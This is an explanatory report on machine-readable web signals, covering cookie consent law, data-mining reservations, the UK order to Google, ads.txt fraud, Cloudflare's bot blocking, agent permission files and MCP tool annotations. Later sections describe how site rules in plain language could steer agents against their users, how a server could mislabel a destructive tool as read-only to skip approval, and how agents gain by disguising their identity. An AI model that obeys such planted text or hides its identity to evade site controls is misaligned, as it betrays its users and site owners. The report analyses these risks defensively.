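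If many people turn the signal on, websites will lose more by complying. The same thing happened with Do Not Track, and advertisers withdrew their support. This time they can't lawfully do so, but the temptation to ignore the signal will grow while the fines stay about the same.

### The European proposal

EU law requires consent for most cookies, and websites usually ask for it with a banner. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting people answer once, in their browser. Article 88b of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws, would have required websites to accept machine-readable consent choices.

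The member states' ambassadors rejected this part on 21 October 2026, when they agreed a negotiating position that deletes the article, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Under their text, if a visitor refuses cookies, the site would have to wait four months before asking again. Sites would not need consent for six purposes, including measuring advertisements matched only to the page's content.

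Supporters of Article 88b blame lobbying for its removal. IAPP's article on cookie banners says media and advertising groups pressed for it, and the campaign group noyb also accuses Google. Both sources support restoring Article 88b, so neither is neutral about why it was removed. But the companies have a clear motive, because a banner lets a site try to persuade each visitor to accept, and a browser setting would take that chance away.

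The article could still return. In September, 19 organisations, businesses and academics asked EU legislators to keep it, according to MLex's *Privacy, consumer groups call for end to cookie banners* (2026). The European Parliament has yet to adopt its own position. In *Daten-Omnibus*, Cornelißen (2026) expects it to do so in February 2027. The two sides must then agree on a final text.

### Reserving rights against data mining

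EU law already gives legal force to another kind of machine-readable refusal. Anyone who trains an AI model on web pages copies them, and copying normally requires the copyright owner's permission. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive removes that requirement for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content, if the person doing it has lawful access. The exception does not apply where the owner has reserved the right "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means".

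In the EU, then, mining is allowed unless the owner validly reserves their rights, in which case the same copying can be infringement. Article 3 lets research organisations mine content for scientific research even if the owner objects. The mining exception also has limits when there is no reservation. A Munich court ruled in November 2025 that it did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised.

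The directive does not name a format. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start, gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples of machine-readable means. Most terms and conditions are ordinary prose, which left courts to decide whether prose counts as machine-readable.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations and to publish a summary of their training content. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's template for the summary asks most companies to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. Site owners can check the list for their domain, but finding it doesn't prove a violation, because the company may have collected the pages before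 the owner objected.

Companies that sign a July 2025 code of practice promise to respect reservations by using crawlers that follow robots.txt, as specified in RFC 9309, and by complying with other suitable machine-readable formats that a standards body has adopted or that owners widely use. The promise on other formats may give legal weight to the training opt-out that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, all signatories, agreed to honour in October 2026. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act's duties still apply to it.

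### How courts have read the signals

Three rulings show how much depends on the legal question and on the exact signal.

| Case | Signal | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| DPG Media v. HowardsHome, Amsterdam, 2024 | robots.txt rules that named certain AI crawlers | No valid reservation against a crawler the file did not name |
| Kneschke v. LAION, Hamburg appeal court, December 2025 | A ban on automated programs in a website's written terms | Not machine-readable with the technology of 2021 |
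| Ziff Davis v. OpenAI, New York, December 2025 | robots.txt | Not a technical measure that controls access |

In the German case, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the non-profit behind the LAION image dataset. In 2021, LAION had downloaded one of his photos from a stock photo agency to check whether the picture matched its caption. The agency's terms, written in English, prohibited the use of automated programs. The lower court ruled for LAION in 2024 because LAION had copied the photo for scientific research. The judges remarked, without needing to decide the point, that a prohibition in plain language might well be machine-readable, since AI systems can understand it.

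The appeal court also decided for LAION but took a stricter view of the reservation. It judged the reservation by what software could do at the time of the download, and Kneschke had not shown that programs in 2021 could reliably interpret such a sentence. The same words might therefore bind a company that downloads the picture today, now that language models can read them. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

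This approach makes sense but gives owners little certainty, because a sentence in a site's terms may become enforceable at some unspecified time as software improves. Owners who forbid AI training in their terms but not in robots.txt, as many in Cui and colleagues' study did, depend on such sentences.

The Dutch ruling shows that robots.txt has gaps too. The publishers had listed several AI crawlers, but HowardsHome, a news monitoring company, used one they had not listed. An owner who refuses a use, for example through the shared training opt-out, does not need to know every crawler's name.

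US copyright law prohibits getting around a technical measure that effectively controls access to a work. Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and Mashable, argued that OpenAI had done this by ignoring robots.txt. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim, comparing the file to a sign that asks visitors to keep off the grass. A crawler needs no password or other key to get past the file. The Robots Exclusion Protocol, the standard that defines robots.txt, states that its rules are not a form of access authorization. The ruling did not settle the separate claim that OpenAI infringed copyright by training on the articles.

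The New York court asked whether robots.txt blocks access. European courts ask whether it expresses a refusal, which it can do without blocking access. The New York ruling therefore doesn't show that robots.txt has no legal effect in general.

These cases also take a long time. The appeal court ruled on what software could read in 2021, when LAION copied Kneschke's picture, but it did so four years later. By then, companies had trained several generations of image models.

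### Britain's order to Google

On 3 June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took a more direct approach by ordering one company, Google, to give publishers control over the use of their content in generative AI. Most of the order took effect on 3 December. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web.

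Google must let publishers keep the content its search crawler collects out of both training and grounding. The controls must cover AI features inside search, such as AI Overviews, and products outside it, such as Gemini. The control over grounding within search was due on 3 December 2026 for parts of a site, along with the rest of the order, and is due in March 2027 for individual pages.

Two other clauses stop Google from undermining such a control. Google may not punish publishers for using it, for example by ranking them lower in ordinary search results, and it may not obtain the withheld content from another source. Publishers had no such protection when the only sure way to keep Google's AI away was to block its crawler and disappear from search.

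In negotiations before the order, Google first argued that a control over fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adapts a model to a task, could harm search rankings, and that page-level controls would require constant recrawling. According to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google later confirmed that it could keep withheld content out of fine-tuning for the models that only write AI answers in search, and that it could build page-level controls in nine months. In the IETF's talks on AI preferences, companies that run both search engines and AI models had said they could not separate the two. Unlike a standards group, the CMA could demand evidence and impose a deadline.

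The order still has gaps. Google may use open datasets even if they contain pages that a publisher has withheld, and it does not have to remove content already in its models. Publishers also still cannot check compliance themselves. Several asked the CMA to make Google run a separate crawler for AI, which they could have detected and blocked. The CMA found this too costly and judged that it could monitor the controls about as well as it could a separate crawler. It will rely on regular reports from Google and on its power to demand information, so the chance of detecting a violation now depends mainly on how closely the CMA checks.

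InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026) reports that sites that use the control to opt out also lose all visits from Google's AI features. In the CMA's consultation, some respondents feared that publishers could not afford to lose these visits now that AI Overviews are so prominent. The PPA, a British publishers' association, welcomed the order but complained that the CMA had left out key recommendations. The CMA has said it may do further work on fair payment if publishers' bargaining position does not improve.

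### Laws with borders, signals without them

A browser sends the same GPC header everywhere, but the law requires website operators to honour it only for residents of certain states. Operators have to either guess where a visitor lives, usually from the IP address, or honour the signal for everybody. A visitor from a state without such a law may get no more protection from GPC than from Do Not Track.

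The UK order covers only what Google's AI features show to people in Britain. It applies to foreign publishers too, so a Canadian newspaper can withhold its articles from answers shown in London, but the order gives it no such right for answers shown in Toronto. The AI Act reaches further, since one of its recitals states that a company offering a model in the EU should respect European reservations wherever it trained the model. No court has yet tested how far that recital extends, and the copyright directive applies only to copying within the EU.

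A national rule sometimes spreads because a company finds it cheaper to run one system than several. The CMA notes that Google-Extended already works globally, and according to InternetUA, Google plans to extend its new search control beyond Britain after testing it there. Publishers elsewhere would then get the control without the legal protections that British publishers have, and Google could withdraw it from them at any time.

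## What changes when the other side can refuse service?

Trading partners can refuse to deal with a company that ignores a signal, whether or not the law penalises it. This has happened in advertising, where website owners publish a file called ads.txt that lists who may sell their advertising space. Once large buyers began to refuse sellers who were not listed, the number of ads.txt files grew from about 11,000 to over 600,000 in little more than a year.

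### Selling space on someone else's website

When a person opens a news page, the site's owner often auctions the advertising space through an ad exchange while the page loads, and advertisers' software bids for it. Until 2017 bidders could not tell which accounts on which exchanges had the right to sell a given site's space. This allowed domain spoofing, in which a fraudster sells space on an obscure site, or space that does not exist, under a famous newspaper's name and keeps the money.

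In September 2017 the Financial Times found 300 accounts selling ad space that purported to be on FT.com, according to Digiday's *The FT warns advertisers after discovering high levels of domain spoofing*. Some offered video ads on 15 exchanges, although the newspaper sold no video ads through exchanges. The newspaper estimated that the fake space was worth £1 million a month.

The IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, had released ads.txt that May. A simplified file for news.example might contain two lines:

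```
adx.example, 1001, DIRECT
resale.example, 2002, RESELLER
```

The first line means that the owner of news.example controls account 1001 at the exchange adx.example. The second allows another company to sell the site's space through account 2002 at resale.example. Every offer of space names a website, an exchange and an account, so a buyer's software can compare it with a saved copy of the file:

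| Offer of space on news.example | In the file? | Buyer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Account 1001 at adx.example | Yes | May bid |
| Account 7777 at adx.example | No | Refuse |
| Account 1001 at other.example | No | Refuse |

The IAB Tech Lab later added a second file, sellers.json, in which each exchange lists its accounts and whom it pays for each one. A buyer can use it to check whether account 1001 exists at adx.example and belongs to the owner of news.example.

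### Google's filter

Publishers were slow to start, even though the file took only a few hours to make. Of the 10,000 most popular domains that sold advertising, 13% adopted it in the first 100 days. By the end of October 2017, 44% had, according to Digiday's *‘It can be good to have a big stick’*. During those weeks, Google announced that its advertising products would filter out unlisted sellers. *Improving protections for publishers* (Kapoor, 2017) and *Preventing unauthorized inventory* (Bjorke, 2017) give Google's counts from before and after the filter started on 8 November.

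| Date | ads.txt files | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October 2017 | About 11,000 | Kapoor |
| 30 November 2017 | Over 100,000 | Bjorke |
| January 2018 | About 164,000 | Digiday |
| Later in 2018 | Over 600,000 | Digiday |

Other companies were pushing too, and some buyers had threatened to drop publishers without a file by the end of 2017. But at Advelvet, a firm that works with publishers on Google's exchange, the share of clients with a file rose from 20% to 100% after Google's announcement.

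At first, Google blocked unlisted sellers only where a publisher had an ads.txt file, so a publisher without one could still sell through any account. Digiday's *Media buyers slow to adopt ads.txt buying* reports that just 23% of media buyers in a 2018 survey bought only listed space. Google offered a setting that excluded all other space, and advertisers used it for 15% of purchases on the platform. Google then announced that this setting would become the default by the end of 2018 (AdExchanger's *Google Strengthens Ads.txt Enforcement*), so a publisher without a file would lose every advertiser who kept the default.

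The Guardian's American arm tested the ads.txt check in early 2018 by buying its own advertising space twice, once with the check and once without. All the money went to the Guardian's own space when the check was on, but only 28% of the money for video did when it was off, according to Digiday's *Guardian US test underlines need for advertisers to enforce ads.txt*. For ordinary display advertisements, 99% reached the Guardian even without the check, so the benefit depended on how attractive the space was to fraudsters. Google took part in the study, and the Guardian did not disclose how much it spent. Few of the other signals have been tested this directly.

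### Did buyers really check?

Bashir, Arshad and colleagues, in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* (2019), followed the 100,000 most popular websites for 15 months. Among sites that auctioned advertising space, adoption rose from 46.6% to 62.3%. They also loaded pages in an automated browser and traced the companies each advertisement passed through. In April 2018, all observed sales went through listed sellers on 46% of sites with an ads.txt file. A year later, the figure was 77%.

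Buyers could still be fooled about the roughly 41% of publishers on Google's exchange that had no file to check. Several exchanges themselves bought space from unlisted sellers, though many of them had called for strict enforcement. Bashir and colleagues could not measure how much fraud the file prevented. They tried to join exchanges as a publisher to run controlled tests, but every exchange they contacted rejected them for having too few visitors.

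About 10% of publishers had at least one invalid line in their files. Of the 2,381 seller names the researchers collected, 1,346 matched no working domain, often because of a typing error. If a publisher misspells an exchange's name, buyers may refuse its genuine ad space, so it has a reason to correct the mistake. This may be why a 2025 study by the trade body IAB Europe found so few invalid lines. PPC Land (2025) reports that 73% of 2,054 European news publishers had the file and 99.83% of the lines were valid. But the researchers could match only about 79% of the valid lines to an exchange's records.

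### Renting a good name

Buyers can check which account will receive the money, but its respectable owner may share it with a site advertisers would avoid. Suppose a sports site has account 1001 and lets a fake-news site use it for a cut of the income. The fake-news site lists account 1001 in its own ads.txt file. The account is in the file and in the exchange's records, so the offer passes the basic checks. Sharing an account between unrelated sites is called dark pooling. Buyers can't reject every shared account, because companies with several websites legitimately use one account for all of them.

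*The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2022) compared 251 misinformation sites with 251 other sites of similar popularity.

| Problem in the ads.txt file | Misinformation sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Names an account that the exchange doesn't list | 83% | 65% |
| Calls an account direct when the exchange lists an intermediary | 64% | 51% |
| Calls an account a reseller's when the exchange lists a publisher | 65% | 47% |

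The researchers call the unlisted accounts fabricated, but the rate among ordinary sites is 65%, so many are probably old accounts or lines copied from elsewhere. The evidence of pooling is stronger, because Vekaria and colleagues also examined the data that browsers exchanged with advertising companies. They confirmed that misinformation sites were using 297 shared accounts on 38 exchanges. Advertisements from 55 well-known brands, including Microsoft and Nike, appeared on such sites.

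Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues collected 456,971 ads.txt files for *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) and found 185,535 supposedly direct accounts that more than one website used. The median such account served four sites, but the median among those serving at least one fake-news site was 336.5. They infer that fake-news sites tend to gather in large pools. Part of the difference would arise by chance, because an account that serves thousands of sites is more likely to include a fake-news site. Still, it is hard to believe that one owner directly controls thousands of unrelated sites.

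A listed seller can also cheat. The sellers behind a fraud called the 404bot got themselves listed in publishers' ads.txt files, then sold fake ad space in those publishers' names alongside real space. An investigator told AdExchanger that the few hundred affected domains had very long files with "lots of parties freely trusted". When the standard was new, Digiday reported that resellers were asking publishers to list them even where no business relationship existed.

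### What ads.txt had that P3P lacked

P3P and ads.txt both rewarded site owners for describing their own sites. Internet Explorer accepted cookies from sites that used P3P, and advertisers bid for space on sites that used ads.txt. But the browser could not check what a site did with personal data, while an advertiser can compare an ads.txt entry with the exchange's records.

Lying is also less profitable, because if a site copies a stranger's account number into its ads.txt file and uses it to sell ad space, the exchange pays the stranger. To profit, the site needs the account holder's cooperation, which is why abuse of ads.txt so often takes the form of pooling. Omissions also hurt the sender, because buyers refuse sellers who aren't listed, whereas in P3P omissions helped the sender.

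However, an exchange earns money from each sale, so it may not check carefully who shares an account. It can also keep an account holder's name confidential in sellers.json, which prevents the buyer from completing the check. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) concludes that these files cannot prevent fraud without enforcement.

### From a request to a block

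A website's owner can similarly refuse AI bots by having an intermediary turn them away, such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of the web. In July 2026 Cloudflare sorted AI bots into three categories: Search bots index pages to answer questions later, Agent bots act in real time for a person, and Training bots collect material for models (Cloudflare, 2026). For each category, an owner can allow the bots, block them everywhere or block them only on pages with advertisements.

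Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced that, for domains joining from 15 September, Cloudflare would by default block Training and Agent bots on pages with advertisements and allow Search bots. According to PPC Land (2026), Cloudflare then published a different plan on 21 August. New customers who said their sites earned money from advertising would start with training disallowed, and all others would start with no restrictions.

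It is unclear which version applied to agents. Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots* (2026), updated on 27 August, still described the July defaults. In October, *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) said that one large network, evidently Cloudflare, now blocked agents by default on such pages.

The August plan also covered crawlers that collect pages for both search and training. These keep their access to sites that disallow training only if their operators meet four conditions:

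- They respect a no-training preference in robots.txt.
- They let owners opt out of AI summaries.
- They show owners which pages were available for training, along with figures on search results.
- They demonstrate publicly that refusing training does not harm a site's place in ordinary search results.

Cloudflare's *Say it once* says that crawlers whose operators won't disclose this are "still blocked when you disallow training". PPC Land noted in August that no major operator offered the page-by-page reporting in the third condition. Cloudflare may find it hard to carry out its threat to block Google's crawler, because Cloudflare's own customers would lose their visitors from Google search.

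Cloudflare also began writing customers' robots.txt files from their blocking settings and adding the names of new bots as they appear. Some crawlers had used mismatches between the file and those settings as an excuse to ignore the file.

An intermediary makes violations riskier because it can act for many sites at once. Suppose a crawler breaks the rules of 300 sites, and each has an independent 1% chance of noticing. If each site acts alone, the crawler can expect to lose access to about three of them. If they all rely on one intermediary that shuts out any crawler caught once, its chance of losing access to all 300 is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Cloudflare, an intermediary for many sites, removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots in 2025 after accusing it of disguising its crawlers.

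### Charging for access

A site owner who can refuse a bot can also charge for access. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing pay per crawl, which uses the HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". When a crawler requests a page, the server responds with the code and a price. If the crawler repeats the request with a header accepting the price, the server sends the page, and Cloudflare charges the crawler's operator and pays the site owner.

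A year later Cloudflare switched to paying publishers when their content contributes to an AI answer. TechCentral.ie's *Cloudflare will start blocking AI crawlers by default on pages with adverts* (2026) explains that a company can crawl an article once and use it a thousand times. A fee per crawl may therefore bear little relation to the article's value. But the new method is harder to audit. A site's server records every crawl, while a publisher paid by use needs a trustworthy count of uses that take place inside the AI company's systems.

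### Proving who is asking

Blocking and charging both depend on knowing whose bot is making a request. A user-agent string can't establish that, so engineers at the IETF have been developing Web Bot Auth, a way for bots to sign their requests. The bot signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to make new signatures.

1. The bot's operator creates the two keys and publishes the public one in a file on its own domain, in the /.well-known/ folder.
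2. For each request, the bot's software uses the private key to sign details such as the name of the site it is visiting, the time and an expiry time a few minutes later.
3. The bot sends the signature in the request's headers, with the address of the operator's key file.
4. The website or its intermediary fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature and the expiry time.
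5. If they are valid, the site knows which domain's operator signed the request and can decide whether to send the page.

A simplified request looks like this:

```
GET /news HTTP/1.1
Host: example.com
Signature-Agent: "https://bot.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1796428800;expires=1796429100;tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:(a long string of characters):
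```

An impostor can copy the name bot.example but can't produce the signature. A stolen signature expires after five minutes, and it won't work at another site because it covers the name example.com. Adding a number that the bot uses only once can also prevent reuse at the same site.

Signatures make it easier to trace a violation to its source (p in the earlier formula) and reduce the risk of blaming an innocent company (q). They don't prove that the bot will obey robots.txt, that its operator won't train on the pages, or that the person it claims to act for agreed to a purchase. A bad operator can register a new domain, create new keys and sign every request correctly. A missing signature also proves little. Even if Perplexity signed all its declared visits, a site couldn't tell who had sent an unsigned one.

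The same limit applies in advertising. The IAB Tech Lab designed ads.cert to let publishers sign offers of ad space, partly because ads.txt required buyers to "blindly trust" the sellers it listed, according to *Establishing Trust in Online Advertising with Signed Transactions* (2020). A signature would show which publisher made an offer, but not whether that publisher spreads misinformation.

### Do websites serve agents that identify themselves?

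*Get In, Decide, Prove* describes a test in which two programs, a simple page fetcher and an automated browser, visited the websites of shops and travel companies. Both programs gave their names and linked to their operator, and neither tried to get past a block. Of the four merchants studied in detail, three refused both programs at their product pages. All three let in an ordinary browser that an AI assistant operated with a person present.

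They then tried the home pages of 555 merchants on 30 September 2026:

| Result | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs could read the page | 391 | 70.5% |
| Only one could | 59 | 10.6% |
| Neither could | 105 | 18.9% |

Neither program could read 29% of the retail sites or 43% of the 35 travel sites, compared with 8% of sports and venue sites. Some of the failures were technical, but 76 sites challenged or refused both programs. Sixty-three sites refused even the request for robots.txt, so an agent trying to follow their rules could not find out what those rules were.

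The study doesn't show that sites turned the programs away because they identified themselves. The researchers sent no matching requests from an undeclared program, and the browser with a person present differed from the programs in other ways too. The programs were also unsigned and not registered with any bot-blocking service, so sites might accept a well-known agent with a signature more often. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues suggest repeating the census with a signed identity.

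If disguised agents do get in more often, though, honest agents are at a disadvantage. Suppose an agent tries 100 shops, and about 81 serve it if it identifies itself, while 95 serve it if it poses as a person's browser. The 81 is roughly the share in the census that at least one program could read. If each shop the agent reaches is worth 1 to its maker, the maker gains 14 by disguising it. The maker then has a reason to be honest only if the expected penalty for the disguise, p·L, is more than 14. If a signature got the agent into 96 shops, the maker would have a reason to be honest even without a penalty.

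A site that blocks every declared agent therefore rewards developers who hide theirs. Courts may not penalize those developers either. In August 2026, an American appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent whose developer had chosen not to identify it in the user-agent string.

### Power and collateral damage

Refusal works best when a few large companies do it, which gives them a lot of power. Of the ads.txt sites tracked by one web index, 99% authorised at least one Google account and 24% authorised the second-largest seller, according to AdExchanger's *Google’s Long-Tail Ads.txt Takeover; The New Barnacles Of Digital Media* (2022). Google helped create ads.txt, runs a leading exchange and sells the software that advertisers use to buy on it. In the merchant census, the researchers could identify a bot-blocking service on 91 sites, and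 61 of those used the same one.

Cloudflare categorizes bots, decides which operators count as verified, and runs a payment scheme. A mistake or a self-interested decision by Cloudflare could shut a small developer out of a large part of the web. Owners of small sites still have reason to accept this arrangement, because they have little bargaining power alone and can't keep track of hundreds of bots.

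Blocking may harm web archives because, like training crawlers, they copy and store whole pages. They also let others read the copies, so an owner who wants to keep pages away from AI companies has a reason to block archives too. An archive that honours robots.txt can ask owners for an exception, but a default block may apply to sites whose owners never thought about archives.

People with disabilities could lose access in two ways. Someone who can't easily use a mouse or read a screen may rely on an AI agent to fill in forms, and a site that blocks the Agent category blocks that person's agent too. Bot detection can also mistake people for bots. Cloudflare is moving towards continuously assessing visitors' behaviour, including cursor movements, and a person who uses a keyboard or voice control may make few of these. How often this happens is unknown.

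Researchers already have to work around blocks, even to collect files meant for programs to read. Papadogiannakis and colleagues collected ads.txt files with the advertising industry's own crawler. They changed only its user-agent string, so that websites would not block it.

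## What are websites, tools and agents now declaring to one another?

An agent with access to a website still has to find out what it may do there. It may also need other companies' tools, or pass part of its task to another company's agent, and its developer usually can't inspect either. Several new machine-readable formats let website owners state what agents may do, and let developers describe their tools and agents.

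| Sender | Receiver | Format | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website owner | Agent | agent-permissions.json, agents.txt, terms.txt | Post at most 10 times an hour |
| Agent's operator | Website | Headers that go with agents.txt and terms.txt | This visit is for personal use |
| Tool's developer | Application that runs the agent | Model Context Protocol annotations | This tool can destroy data |
| Agent's operator | Other agents | Agent2Agent agent cards | This agent plans driving routes |
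| Agent's developer | The public | Safety documentation | Results of safety tests |

The website owner's rules are mainly requests. The other rows are self-descriptions, which can follow their format perfectly and still be false.

### Rules for a single button

Marro and colleagues propose that site owners publish a file named agent-permissions.json in the /.well-known/ folder. An owner can also link a page to its own file, which then overrides the site-wide one. Most of the rules concern elements of a page, such as buttons and links. This one comes from their examples:

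```
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#post",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": {
    "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 3600 }
  }
}
```

The selector matches the "Post" button, and the rule lets an agent click it at most 10 times an hour (3,600 seconds). Other verbs cover reading text, submitting forms and playing media. An owner who limits clicks may therefore need a second rule for agents that submit the same form without clicking the button.

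The owner covers conduct that can't be tied to a single button with plain-language guidelines, each starting with a word such as MUST or MUST NOT. The file can also point to the site's application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a program post or look something up without operating the page. Marro and colleagues want agents to use APIs where they exist, because they are more reliable than clicking through pages.

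| Rule in the examples | What makes a willing agent follow it |
|---|---|
| Don't click elements marked "no-agent" | The browser software blocks the click |
| Click "Post" at most 10 times an hour | The agent's software counts the clicks |
| Ask a person before following any link | The agent's software pauses for an answer |
| Add "_bot" to the username of a new account | The model's judgment |
| Don't message users, except administrators | The model's judgment |

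Marro and colleagues built a software library that checks the file before the browser carries out an action. If the rules forbid a click, the library blocks it, whatever the model outputs. The guidelines only go into the model's instructions, so the model might not follow them.

Even the strict checks run on the agent's side, so they work only if the agent's developer installs them. The confirmation flag is much harder to police than the hourly limit, because the site can count posts on its own server but can't see whether a person approved a click. The flag could also annoy users, because an agent that follows 40 links would interrupt its user 40 times.

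The example also has no field to specify whose actions count toward the hourly limit. If 500 people each send an agent that posts 10 times an hour, every agent obeys the rule and the site receives 5,000 posts an hour.

Plain-language rules also carry a risk that robots.txt did not. A crawler looks for a few fixed words and skips the rest, but a language model may act on any sentence it reads. A dishonest site could use its "rules" to steer an agent away from what its user wants. Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file as untrusted text and check it against the user's instructions.

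They expect the file to suit shops, government portals and booking sites, which benefit when an agent completes a task. A site that depends on advertising may lose money even when agents behave well.

### Is agents.txt more than an honour system?

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, start from the principle that an agent should have the same access as the person it represents. Their agents.txt file sorts visitors by type:

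```
[personal-agent]
allow: true
rate-limit: 100000 tokens/day

[training-crawler]
allow: conditional
license-required: true

[malicious-bot]
allow: false
```

In the agents.txt design by Bandara and colleagues, an agent sends extra headers with each request to state what it is, whom it represents and how the page will be used. A server that receives "Agent-Intent: training" can automatically apply its rules for training crawlers. For this reason, they write that agents.txt "is not an honor system".

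The claim holds for only part of the design. A person who pays for a subscription can give their agent a token, and the server can check that the token is genuine, but not that the agent's stated purpose is true. A company that collects training data can write "personal-use" instead of "training" and get the more generous rules. Bandara and colleagues propose a digital signature to stop one company's agent from posing as another's, but an agent can still misstate its purpose in a signed request.

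An operator can also easily inflate its daily allowance if the server relies on what agents say about their users. An operator that claims to represent 1,000 anonymous people could ask for 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million tokens a day. The rule for malicious bots has the same flaw as the evil bit, because an attacker gains nothing by labelling itself malicious.

### terms.txt: paying for honesty

Chowdhury's terms.txt lets an owner allow, refuse or charge for each purpose in each part of a site. These are the terms in his example file:

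| Visitor | /articles/ | /premium/ |
|---|---|---|
| Program that doesn't sign its requests | Free | Must sign first |
| Agent acting for a person | Free, with a token for that person's access | $0.01 per request, with a token |
| Crawler collecting training data | $0.002 per request | Refused |

The server does more here than in an ordinary robots.txt exchange. It checks the signature, the token and any payment before sending the page, then issues a signed receipt recording the declared purpose. If a company declares "search" but never sends the site any visitors, the owner can use the receipts to challenge it. Chowdhury leaves how a company uses a page after receiving it to contracts, since no header can control that.

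In the example, however, a company that wants a million articles for training would pay $2,000 if it signed its requests and declared the purpose, but nothing if it left them unsigned. The owner could prevent this by requiring signatures on articles too, but that would turn away ordinary browsers and honest programs that can't yet sign. The premium pages are better protected because the site blocks unsigned requests for them.

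Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. In Chowdhury's test on one machine, the checks for signed requests added between 0.20 and 0.65 milliseconds, though he has not yet tried the system on real traffic. He says he would be proved wrong if sites published terms and issued receipts for a year and AI companies did not change their behavior, because the incentive would then have to lie elsewhere.

Nobody seems to have counted how many sites publish agent-permissions.json, agents.txt or terms.txt, but figures for related formats suggest that very few do. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score* reports that about 4% of the 200,000 most visited domains stated preferences about AI use in robots.txt in April 2026. Fewer than 15 sites had either of two newer files that describe a site's tools and programming interfaces to agents.

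### What tools say about themselves

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, is the common way to connect agents to outside tools. A program called a server offers the tools. The application that runs the model, called the host, shows them to the model and passes on its calls. A simplified entry for a tool might read:

```
{
  "name": "delete_file",
  "description": "Permanently deletes a file",
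  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": true }
}
```

The server's developer can answer four yes-or-no questions in the annotations.

| Annotation | Question | Answer assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave everything as it was? | No |
| destructiveHint | If it changes things, can it destroy something? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
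| openWorldHint | Does it deal with things outside its own system? | Yes |

A host might let a read-only tool run without asking the user but show a warning before a destructive one. A tool with no annotations is assumed to be potentially destructive, which avoids P3P's mistake of treating a missing declaration as a promise.

The protocol's developers argued about whether such hints were worth having. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked how a host could use information it couldn't trust. Another participant wanted hosts to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. They settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each host decide how much weight to give it. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires hosts' software to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers.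 It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

A server's warning that a tool is destructive is more credible than its assurance that a tool is read-only. A dishonest server gains little by calling a harmless tool destructive, but it may gain a lot by calling a destructive tool read-only, since the host may then run it without asking the user. A cautious host can therefore heed warnings from any server but accept assurances only from servers it trusts.

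Annotations also describe one tool at a time. A tool that searches a person's email and one that sends messages may each be safe alone, but together they give an agent a way to leak private emails. In March 2026, the protocol's developers were considering five proposals for new annotations or related features, some of which address such combinations.

### How many tools have annotations, and who reads them?

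The share of MCP tools with annotations varies widely by sample. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), 325 of 1,856 tools (18%) had annotations. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found them on 41% of 2,766 tools. In that sample, 72 servers annotated every tool and 122 annotated none, so it seems that developers choose whether to annotate a whole server, or their software determines this for them.

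The largest count, in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026), covered 98,291 tools on servers in the official registry and found destructiveHint on 65.8% of them. The hint is meaningful only for tools that change things, so it gives the host no information about a read-only tool. But only 12.9% had a classification that applied, and 3.1% declared a destructive operation.

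The tools that can do damage matter most for safety. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the source code of 1,000 servers. It counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. It estimates that 70% of such tools have neither a destructive annotation nor a confirmation step of their own, although the uncertainty is large (43% to 88%).

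They also read the code of 41 open-source hosts and toolkits for building agents, to see what happens by default when a model calls an ordinary tool:

| Default behaviour | Hosts and toolkits |
|---|---|
| No approval step | 32 |
| Asks the user before ordinary calls | 7 |
| Decides from the annotations | 1 |
| Lets a language model decide | 1 |

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, is the one that decides from annotations. VS Code normally asks for confirmation but skips this step for tools marked read-only. Marking a tool destructive changed nothing in 39 of the 41 programs. The cautious defaults in the specification protect few people because most of this software never checks them.

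The sample makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is for ordinary users. Sixteen of the 41 are toolkits, most of which offer application developers a way to add approval. The researchers also used documentation to assess seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor. Adding these to the 25 open-source applications lowered the share of combinations of application and destructive tool with no enforced approval from 60.7% to 47.5%.

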